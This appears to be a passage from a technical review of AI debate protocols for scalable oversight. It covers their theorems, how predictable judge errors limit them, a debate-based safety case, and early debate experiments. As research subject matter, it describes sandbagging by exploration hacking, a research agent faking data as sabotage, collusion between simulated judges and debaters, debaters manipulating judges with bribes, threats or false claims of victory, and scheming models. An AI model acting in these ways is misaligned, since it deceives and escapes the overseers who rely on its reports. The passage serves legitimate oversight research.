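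The judge achieves this by leaving most of her work to the debaters. Suppose a circuit with m gates could compute the verdict from the whole debate. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic writes down the address of one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the address, which is log₂ m bits long, and then three more bits, which are the proposer's values for that gate's output and inputs. The critic wins if the output does not follow from the inputs.

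For an input of a million bits, the judge must inspect at least 20 bits if every input bit matters to the problem, because a judge who inspects fewer cannot reach a million different positions. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit. It is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion, which is still very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate about 20 queries for an input of this size, however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum for such problems, not the upper limit.

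The critic's address only tells the judge where to look, so she doesn't have to trust it. But if the critic picks a sound gate, the judge rules for the proposer, however many errors there are elsewhere. The judge can read so little because the critic does all the searching, and this theorem again gives the critic unlimited computation.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano showed in 2020 that when debaters have limits, a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is flawed somewhere, although neither can find the flaw. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) report that such arguments had emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, and they use an example about prime numbers to explain the problem.

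Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two large random primes, and the proposer claims that x is prime. With the Miller–Rabin test, both debaters can quickly establish that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the security of RSA depends on this. The proposer divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At most two of these ten claims are false, but the critic can't tell which. The critic picks a range, the proposer divides it into ten more, and so on until a single number is left. A critic that guesses at every step will end on a factor in about two of every 10⁶⁰⁰ debates. In all the others, the judge finds that the last number does not divide x and rules for the proposer.

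If x were prime, an honest proposer could make the same argument and a dishonest critic could complain that there must be a mistake somewhere, so the judge would see much the same exchange in both cases. In the earlier example of a critic who always objects, when the critic couldn't produce a failing input, the judge could count that as evidence for the program, because the critic would have found one for most wrong programs. Here the critic fails to find a factor whether or not one exists, so the judge learns nothing from its failure.

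In this example the critic could ask the judge to trust the Miller–Rabin test instead, because the test has been proven correct. But many of the doubts experts raise have no proven test behind them. A reviewer may be sure that a tangled thousand-line function contains bugs without being able to point to one. If the judge rejected every long argument that somebody doubts, she would also reject correct ones.

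### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscated arguments by not splitting claims during the debate. It applies to tasks that a person could check in full, in T steps, given enough time. The proposer writes out all T steps, the critic names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example of the 600-digit number, the proposer would have to write a line for every possible factor, which it can't do. When an argument is short enough to write out, the critic can go through every line, so it can find any flaw.

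They proved that an honest debater then needs only on the order of T log T steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The human judge answers a constant number of questions, however large T is. To get this result for all such tasks, they add cross-examination, which lets a debater question a fresh copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. A liar's copies then have to agree with one another without knowing what else has been said.

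People can answer the same question differently, so a second version lets the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability for each answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this version with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic challenges the prediction, the question goes to human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

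This version needs an additional condition, because many small errors in predicting people can add up. It requires that if no prediction is off by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgments then grows with K² but not with T. It can still be large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives around 20 million samples for the one disputed step. Constants in proofs are often far from the best possible, and a computer-checked version of the theorem has different ones, but the result is not an estimate of how many samples an actual study would need.

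The proposer's burden is greater. For a large change to a software system, it would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. A model may also reach a correct conclusion by reasoning that is short but that no person could follow, and doubly-efficient debate does not help if the version a person could check is too long to write.

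In actual use, the debate still runs, but no person takes part. The proposer's answer stands unless the critic objects, so users are relying on the critic to object when the answer is wrong.

### Estimating instead of locating

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, goes back to splitting claims, but the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer (the prover) divides its claim into sub-claims, and the critic (the estimator) estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks one sub-claim and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The judge answers a question only in the last round. Apart from a small initial reward, the proposer is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the critic's error, and the critic loses whatever the proposer gains.

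Suppose a proposer makes ten sub-claims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The critic gives each a probability of 0.9. Whichever sub-claim the proposer picks, the judge will find it true nine times out of ten. If the proposer says 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 0.9 is too high does no better. The proposer gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument because it knows no more than the critic about where the flaw is.

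The same move can hurt an honest proposer. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest critic can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The critic's probability for each sub-claim is then off by only 0.1, but it is completely wrong about the conclusion. With 99 sub-claims, each error shrinks to about 0.01, so even a proposer that knows everything has little to gain by pointing out any one error.

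Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for honest proposers only if the proposers' arguments are stable. A way of splitting a claim into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. Their example is the claim that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, the answers would have to be wrong for a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones. If the errors always fall on such a quarter, chosen at random, the answer about each supportive study is wrong with probability ¼ and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4.

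If the proposer knows the answers and has a stable way to split the claim, it can get an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate (the number of times it splits a claim). Against any given proposer, some critic of limited size can hold the average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This limit does not depend on stability. A proposer with an unstable argument does badly whether the argument is right or wrong. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejection, which protects the judge but excludes some valid arguments, such as long mathematical proofs in which every step matters. The authors suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs in those cases.

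These guarantees have limits. The one about dishonest proposers holds only on average over a set of questions, so the judge's payoffs may favour the wrong debater on a particular question. It also assumes that the critic adapts to a proposer whose strategy is already fixed, so the paper recommends several training updates to the critic for every update to the proposer. The proof builds the critic by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. It shows that a suitable critic exists, but not that training will find it. The limit on the critic's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and far too large to be practical for 99.

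The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and joined as authors for the July 2026 version. They also noticed that the corrected condition was the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already used.

### Testing an argument for fragility

With Brown-Cohen, the same three researchers then built a simpler protocol around this quantity. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have everyone agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are", and on a limit ρ. The proposer answers the original question, and each round then has three steps:

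1. The proposer splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. It loses at once if the agreed rule, applied to these answers, does not give the answer it is defending.
2. The critic calculates how fragile the argument is, and the proposer loses if the result is above ρ.
3. The critic picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that one.

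After d rounds, the judge answers the question that is left. The proposer wins if her answer matches its own.

The calculation in step 2 concerns sensitive blocks. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing the proposer's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can give to the sensitive blocks without putting more than 1 on any sub-claim:

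maximise Σ w_B, with every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

minimise Σ t_i, with every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the sub-claims i in B

The critic solves the dual and picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights.

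Suppose a conclusion depends on 99 sub-claims by majority rule, and the proposer says 66 of them are true. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be false for fewer than 50 to be true, so the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 sub-claims. The best solution to the dual gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of 0. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, so a limit of ρ = 4 allows the argument. The critic then picks one of the 66 at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of them are false, so the critic has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 percent, of picking a false one.

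The same reasoning works for any rule. Suppose the proposer is defending a false answer and passes the first two steps. Some of its answers must be wrong, since correct ones would have led the rule to the right conclusion. Correcting all the wrong answers changes the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and the dual gives that block a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so the critic picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The proposer then has a smaller false answer to defend, and the argument repeats. After d rounds, with probability at least ρ^(−d), the proposer has either already lost or faces the judge with a false answer. This proves the theorem that one run exposes a false claim with at least that probability, whatever the proposer does.

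With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is 1/64. The chance of missing a lie in m independent runs is at most (63/64)^m, which falls below 5 percent at m = 191. The judge answers one small question per run, so she answers 191 in total about an argument with 99³ = 970,299 smallest parts. An honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can reject the claim after a single loss.

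This saving depends on the kind of argument. The table applies the same calculation to other arguments with 99 sub-claims, assuming each round has the same form.

| Rule and the proposer's answers | Fewest false answers that change the conclusion | Sensitivity | Runs for a 95% chance of exposure in a three-round debate (ρ rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 99 said to be true | 50 | 1.98 | 23 |
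| Majority, 66 said to be true | 17 | 3.88 | 191 |
| Majority, 55 said to be true | 6 | 9.17 | 2,995 |
| Majority, 50 said to be true | 1 | 50 | about 374,000 |
| All must be true, all 99 said to be true | 1 | 99 | about 2.9 million |

In the last row, each sub-claim is a sensitive block on its own, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 99. The judge would do better to check all 970,299 parts once. If the limit on ρ is low, a proposer who makes this argument loses in the first round, even if every step is correct. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable where people's judgments are imprecise, because an argument deserves suspicion if one wrong answer among many uncertain ones would make it fail.

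Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol protects the judge on every question, and each debater's best policy is to follow the rules whatever the other does. The critic also only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the answers; it doesn't have to know which ones are false.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better as long as human judgment is a black box. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest critic, sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can talk to the proposer without limit. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and the checker asks the oracle m questions. Because its questions are limited, there is always a set of answers to the smallest sub-claims that the checker is unlikely to look at, and changing them would make the original claim false. That change alters the checker's probability of accepting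 the claim by at most m/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. A checker that is right at least 95 percent of the time both before and after the change therefore needs at least 0.9ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, it needs at least 58 questions, while the protocol uses 191.

The bound covers the critic's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, a person could settle the same dispute by answering one question, but the critic would first have to go through all 970,299 parts. When the argument is fragile, no protocol can spare both the judge and the critic this work unless it uses something about human judgment besides the answers to their questions.

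### Whether a second debater is needed

The critic in this last protocol solves a linear program and draws a random number. An ordinary computer program could do both, so the guarantee does not depend on a second model that is as capable as the first or plays to win.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar point in *How to Avoid Debate*, which proposes an alternative to debate. They object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. In their alternative, a single untrusted prover convinces the judge. Other researchers had already proved that no such method can work for every computation that relies on a black box, because the result may depend on every one of the black box's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers changes.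 The judge can then check a random sample, and in one version of the method she needs only on the order of 1/ε answers. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Li and colleagues note that robustness in this sense is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. But Chen and colleagues need the entire computation to be fixed in advance, while Li and colleagues let the proposer decide how to split each claim as the debate proceeds. In both cases, the form of the argument is the judge's main protection. An insightful critic would matter for the fragile arguments that these methods reject, but for those arguments the theory offers critics of limited ability little beyond writing everything out.

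### What the proofs assume about the judge

All these protocols replace trust in the debaters with trust in the judge's answers to the smallest questions. The protocol of Li and colleagues defines the true answer to a smallest question as whatever the oracle returns, and the truth of every larger claim follows from those answers. Under this definition, the judge cannot be wrong. If people answer the small questions wrongly in practice, the protocol will establish what follows from their mistakes.

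The judge also has to approve the rule for inferring the whole claim from its parts. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Debaters can check what the papers show, but that check cannot reveal that journals rarely published studies that found no effect. The theory assumes that people can easily recognise a valid way of splitting a claim, and it excludes any split they can't recognise as valid.

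An oracle is also immune to persuasion. It answers a given question the same way, or with the same probabilities, regardless of who asks or what they said before. But the proposer chooses the wording of the sub-claims, and a person may answer "Is this study reliable?" differently from "Does this study have a clear flaw?" The model treats these as two separate questions, each with its own correct answer.

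If the judge makes even rare random mistakes, a single loss no longer proves that the proposer's claim is false. Suppose the claim is true and she gets 1 percent of the smallest questions wrong. Over the 191 runs in the example above, she has about an 85 percent chance of rejecting at least one correct answer. She would have to compare loss rates instead, which are about 1 percent for an honest proposer and at least 2.5 percent for a dishonest one. If ρ is 10, the dishonest proposer's rate may be as low as 1.1 percent, and telling the two apart would take on the order of 100,000 runs.

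In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for judges whose answers vary at random, but left open what happens when a judge is consistently wrong about some questions. If a proposer can predict which questions those are, it can split its claims so that the debate ends on one of them, and running the debate again will repeat the mistake.

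## Arguments about judges whose errors are predictable

A judge who gets 1 percent of final questions wrong does little harm if her mistakes are random, because a debater with a true claim still wins 99 percent of the time. But a dishonest debater that can predict her mistakes and steer every debate to one of them may win nearly every time, even though she is still 99 percent accurate on ordinary questions.

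Steering is easier when a claim can be split in many ways. Suppose a proposer can choose among 500 final questions, and the judge is wrong about 1 percent of questions, scattered at random. The chance that she would answer all 500 correctly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. Larger claims can usually be split in more ways, so the claims for which people most want debate may also be the easiest to steer. The proposer can also choose the wording. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

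### A debate that ends in the wrong place

A company's security software has flagged an employee's account as hijacked. The software flags 99 percent of hijacked accounts and 1 percent of other accounts, and one account in 1,000 is hijacked. The proposer claims that the account has probably been hijacked. It splits this claim into two parts, that the three figures are correct and that, given these figures, a flagged account is more likely hijacked than not.

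The critic knows that the figures are correct, so it challenges the second part. Out of 100,000 accounts, 100 are hijacked. The software flags 99 of these and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only about 9 percent of flagged accounts are hijacked. But this is the last round, and the judge has to answer. People often ignore how rare something is when they interpret a test for it, which is called base-rate neglect. A judge who does this will think that such an accurate alarm is nearly always right, and will rule for the proposer.

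The critic correctly picked the only false part of the argument. One more round might have prevented the judge's error if the rules had required the proposer to state how many flagged accounts of each kind to expect. She could then have compared 99 with 999. A proposer that controls the splitting has an incentive to avoid that step.

### A safety case that depends on the judge

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take people a week or two to answer, and after about 12 hours it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses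 on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

The argument has four main claims, which the table gives in order.

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much from another policy | A proof that suitable debaters exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the models are not avoiding winning strategies | A known way to get the last kind of evidence, and a firm link between the theory and real training |
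| At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof that debate matches a much longer ideal process, and tests of the judges | Evidence that small errors do not change the result, and a standard for how much judge error is acceptable |
| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | A substitute for settings where even a few errors are dangerous |
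| That error rate is too low for the agent to cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A way to rule out slow, subtle sabotage and coordination between copies |

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, both debaters might withhold a good counterargument that they do not want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could go wrong, but they call that view mostly a hunch and leave the box for supporting evidence empty. They also leave the evidence box empty for stability, the assumption that small errors do not change the result.

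The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of every branch. The process is too large to run, but a good debate should give almost the same answers. The safety case then requires those answers to be true. If judges make systematic mistakes at the ends of the branches, even a perfect debate will reproduce them.

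In the sketch, a model that simulates human judgment gives the verdicts during training. Developers therefore need to show that human judgments are accurate enough and that the model simulates them accurately enough. They could test people in trial debates about mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results may not apply to other subjects. Where the answers are unknown, they could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. The simulated judge might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

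Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they do not know how low systematic error must be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise calls for experiments with people to find out whether human judges meet a quality threshold.

Judges can also go wrong because each sees only one branch of the debate. A proposer might say in one branch that the agent completed 90 of 100 experiments, meaning that 90 ran without crashing, and in another that a completed experiment gives a valid result, using "completed" in a stricter sense. Each statement is true in its own sense, so a judge who sees only one of them has no reason to object. Cross-examination can expose the change of meaning by making the proposer commit to one definition. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol on which Buhl and colleagues base their sketch,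 has no such safeguard.

Repeating the debate doesn't solve the problem either. As a final check in the sketch, the developers use a paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate independently missed a false paper 10 percent of the time, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 times. But the paper can pass all five if it exploits a mistake the judge always makes.

The fourth claim also needs care because an average error rate does not show how errors are spread across runs. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 percent makes ten errors per run on average. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and errors are independent, a run will almost never contain that many. But the average would be the same with 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others. An agent that can predict when the judge will miss its errors has no reason to spread them evenly. Buhl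 and colleagues guard against part of this risk by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible and by resetting the datacentre so that errors cannot build up between runs.

They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published prover-estimator debate, but their proof takes the judge's answers as given.

### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

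In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a rule for judges who are wrong about at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, when it isn't known which questions those are. Before the debate, the critic chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. If the debate reaches one of them, the critic may replace the judge's answer with any other.

Letting the critic replace some of the judge's answers protects the judge, though it sounds unfair to the proposer. If a false claim can win only by reaching questions she gets wrong, the critic can choose exactly those questions and substitute the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with a perfect judge, and the claim loses. A true claim wins only if it survives the most damaging replacements the critic is allowed to make.

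For example, let μ consist of 1,000 equally likely questions and let ε be 1 percent, so that the critic can overrule ten answers. Suppose a claim depends on most of its 99 sub-claims being true, and each sub-claim is one question. If 66 are true, the claim survives, because the critic would have to reverse 17 answers to defeat it. If only 55 are true, six reversals are enough. An argument that needs every step to be true fails after one reversal. Like the sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues, the rule therefore favours arguments that can withstand some wrong answers.

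If μ covers a million questions, however, one percent is 10,000 answers, and the critic can overrule all 99 that matter. A reader of the proposal illustrated this objection with the question of whether a particular computer program ever halts. Only a tiny fraction of possible questions about programs are relevant to that question, so the critic can reject every relevant answer. The proposer then wins only if it can prove its claim without the judge's help.

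One suggested response was to set ε by trial, raising it until debate stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. This shows how much protection developers can get while debate still makes progress, but that may be less than they need. Another suggestion was to have teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and compare their answers with the judge's. That would give some idea of the error rate, but on many questions nobody has true answers to check the experts against.

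The choice of μ is just as difficult. Suppose people err on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, and trained debaters end 30 percent of debates on the questions people get wrong. If μ is the set of questions on which debates end, a 1 percent allowance lets the critic correct only a thirtieth of the errors. If μ is the set of questions people normally meet, the critic can correct all of them. But it can also overrule the judge on any question that people never normally meet, however well she answers it, because such questions use up none of its allowance. Developers can observe where debates end, but nobody has a full description of the questions people normally meet.

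The rule also depends on the critic knowing where the judge makes mistakes. A complete list of rejected questions would be too long to write down, so the researchers suggest having a frozen copy of the critic decide whether to reject each question. A random sample from μ would show whether the copy rejects too many. The copy must work out in advance which answers will matter, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be very hard. A critic with limited computing power can also correct only sets of errors that it can describe efficiently.

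### Juries with different blind spots

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

The classic argument for juries is Condorcet's theorem. If eleven jurors are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 99 percent of the time. But if each is wrong 80 percent of the time on a certain kind of question, the majority is right only about 1 percent of the time. Adding jurors who all neglect base rates would therefore make the wrong verdict about the hijacked account more likely.

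How the jurors' errors overlap is therefore what matters. The table shows possible outcomes for three judges who each get a fixed 5 percent of questions wrong.

| Overlap of the judges' errors | Questions the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same question | none |
| Errors fall independently | 0.7 percent |
| All three err on the same questions | 5 percent |
| Every difficult question misleads exactly two judges | 7.5 percent |

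The last row shows that a jury can be worse than any of its members. Even the second row may offer limited protection, because a dishonest debater needs to reach only one question that misleads the majority. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial. An experiment with fixed debaters measures the average case instead. Diversity still helps if it leaves too few usable questions for debaters to find, but that depends on how well they search.

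Designers of a jury must also decide how much weight to give confident jurors, whether to let jurors discuss the case, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues tested several of these choices and found, for instance, that identical models that shared a false belief tended to keep it.

If debaters can exploit errors that judges share, unanimity may be a bad sign. *When consensus acquits* considers a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. Standard theory assumes that the judges' information is independent, so each extra vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. The Sanhedrin's rule makes sense when the same influence may have swayed every judge.

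In debate, a unanimous vote can also be weaker evidence than a split one. Suppose nine jurors each independently accept a right answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, except that for 5 percent of wrong answers, the proposer has found an argument that persuades everyone. A right answer is then about 82 times as likely as a wrong one to receive a 7–2 vote in favour, but only 2.7 times as likely to receive a 9–0 vote. Starting from even odds, an observer should be 99 percent confident that the answer is right after the split vote, but only 73 percent confident after the unanimous one.

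Developers can also change the debate instead of the jury, and Carro and colleagues plan to study such changes as a complement to better judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This resembles the rejection rule and has the same weakness, because a dishonest debater could block questions that the judge would have answered well.

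### Ten papers that share an assumption

A judge who answers every small question correctly can still make a mistake when she combines the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this problem in a future where AI agents do most of the research on whether the next model is safe. Somebody must combine their results into one estimate of the chance that the model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The uncertainties in these results are correlated because the agents share training data and their papers share methods. Human reviewers may also have the same biases.

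Suppose ten papers each report that a model passed a test for scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes such a test, while a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, an observer who started at even odds should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and a scheming model would pass every test if it were false. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, more than 90 times as high.

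A critic that challenges the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because the mistake is in counting them as ten separate reasons. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated, uncertain judgments. Debate usually turns a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if its parts are true.

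The best reply is that a critic can attack the combination itself by naming the assumption the papers share. This would help the judge, and debaters have a reason to do it. But the judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to fail and how many papers depend on it, and experts may disagree about both. Comparing papers two at a time also misses some dependencies. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would make them easier to combine, but the judge would then have to trust its choice.

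The protocols with stability conditions offer a partial answer, because their guarantees hold however the errors are arranged. Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of ten papers are right, and each paper has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more papers are wrong is about 0.16 percent. If they are correlated in the worst possible way, it is 20 percent. A stable argument is safe to use if a 20 percent risk is acceptable, but it doesn't give the judge the extra confidence that independent errors would justify, and a safety assessment built from many weak results needs that confidence.

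*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also casts doubt on Buhl and colleagues' expectation that people have less systematic bias in AI research, which is one reason they chose that setting. The paper points to judgments that could be systematically wrong, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a larger one. Physicists made comparable misjudgments when they believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, but later experiments corrected them. AI developers may not be able to correct a mistake in time if the first clear sign of it is harm done by a deployed model.

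Training could make this worse, since research optimised for human approval will keep the errors that reviewers do not notice. Both views could be right about different tasks. People can probably judge an experiment's code much more reliably than its implications for safety, and a safety case depends on both judgements.

### Whether every flaw can be explained

A judge's initial mistakes may not matter if somebody can always correct them. A defeater is a consideration that, once understood, removes an argument's support. In the hijacked-account example, the count of 99 real alarms against 999 false ones is a defeater. Debate can work without splitting everything into easy questions if every bad argument has a defeater that a debater can find and explain. Bad defeaters need defeaters too, because a dishonest debater may use them to attack good arguments. People shorten this assumption to "defeaters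 have defeaters".

The assumption is attractive because it is weaker than assuming the judge is an oracle. She can have many biases as long as she recognises a flaw when a debater explains it. The critic also only has to show what is wrong with one argument, which can be much easier than establishing the truth. For example, if a proposer offers a short route between cities, a critic can name a city it leaves out, and the judge can check whether that city is on the route.

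Obfuscated arguments are a counterexample, because they have flaws that neither debater can find. In other cases, a debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to say why. Buhl and colleagues mention research taste, which people learn from many examples and may not be able to defend step by step. An experienced researcher may rightly distrust a plan even if its proposer can answer every objection she can put into words. An AI critic's best objection may also use concepts that no person understands.

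More seriously, one debater might stop the judge from responding to the explanation at all. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. Critics of debate compare this to an attack on computer software, where a warning sent to a machine may do no good once an attacker controls it. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, proposers without an opponent learned cruder tricks, such as announcing that the judge was convinced.

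Defenders of debate answer that the other debater can expose an attempt at manipulation, and the manipulator then loses. This works if manipulating a judge is harder than showing her that she is being manipulated, but it fails against an attack that succeeds as soon as she reads it. Protocols in which the judge reads very little should give debaters fewer opportunities for such attacks, but they do not help if the final question is one she reliably gets wrong.

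Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, argued about scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong contributor gustaf (2026), records their opening positions. Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of systems far more intelligent than people. Irving, by then chief scientist of Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

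When the judge is weaker than the debaters, the pessimistic case is strongest as a point about search. A debater far more capable than the judge can explore her reactions more thoroughly than any researcher could, and it needs to find only one error it can exploit. The optimistic reply is that the opposing debater is just as capable and is rewarded for finding the error first. This reply seems good for finding errors but not for explaining them, because a more capable critic does not make the judge better at understanding.

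The safety case that Irving co-wrote in 2025 covers a system only slightly more capable than people, in a setting where a few errors do little damage. Irving and his co-authors hope that such systems could help with research on aligning stronger ones. Even if Yudkowsky is right about far more intelligent systems, a judge might be able to supervise these earlier ones. The danger is that these systems would learn the judge's blind spots and carry them into the research on their successors.

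## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source

Theory can't settle how often a judge's blind spots outweigh the help she gets from debaters, so researchers have also run debates on questions with known answers. These experiments need debaters who are stronger than the judge. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning, by showing them something the judge could not see. Most experiments up to 2024 used this approach.

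### Debaters who can only show pixels

Irving and colleagues began with a standard collection of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole image. They had trained it to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels, and it was right 48.2 percent of the time with four pixels and 59.4 percent with six.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels until the judge had four or six. The winner was the debater whose digit then got the higher score from the judge network. A search program, not a trained debater, chose each pixel by trying thousands of continuations on the judge itself. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater won against all nine wrong digits.

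Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 85.2 percent with four pixels and 88.9 percent with six. Much of the gain came from making the liar name its digit in advance. When the liar could change its target during the game, because any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was only 59.7 percent with four pixels and 74.4 percent with six.

The experiment tests evidence with almost no testimony. Debaters cannot fake pixels, and the network's score depends on where the revealed pixels are, regardless of who revealed them. The only testimony is the digit each debater claims. These claims narrow the choice from ten digits to two, but they can't favour either side because each debater makes one.

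A debater can still choose which true pixels to show. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. An honest debater could have refuted a false claim of an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels. Protocols for harder questions can have the same fault if they let debaters show what is present but not what is missing.

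Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, could use his pixel to show that the spot is not green. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that it is green and has to invent another explanation, such as a blade of grass. Alice can then ask why there is no green above or below it. A single checkable pixel can make many unchecked statements more credible, as in the economic models where a little provability is enough. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had only played it informally.

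*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the digit results promising and asked whether truth would keep its advantage when statements are hard to fact-check. Kovařík and Carey mention that Kovařík trained an image classifier through debate in 2019. Other researchers moved from images to language.

### Stories that only the debaters have read

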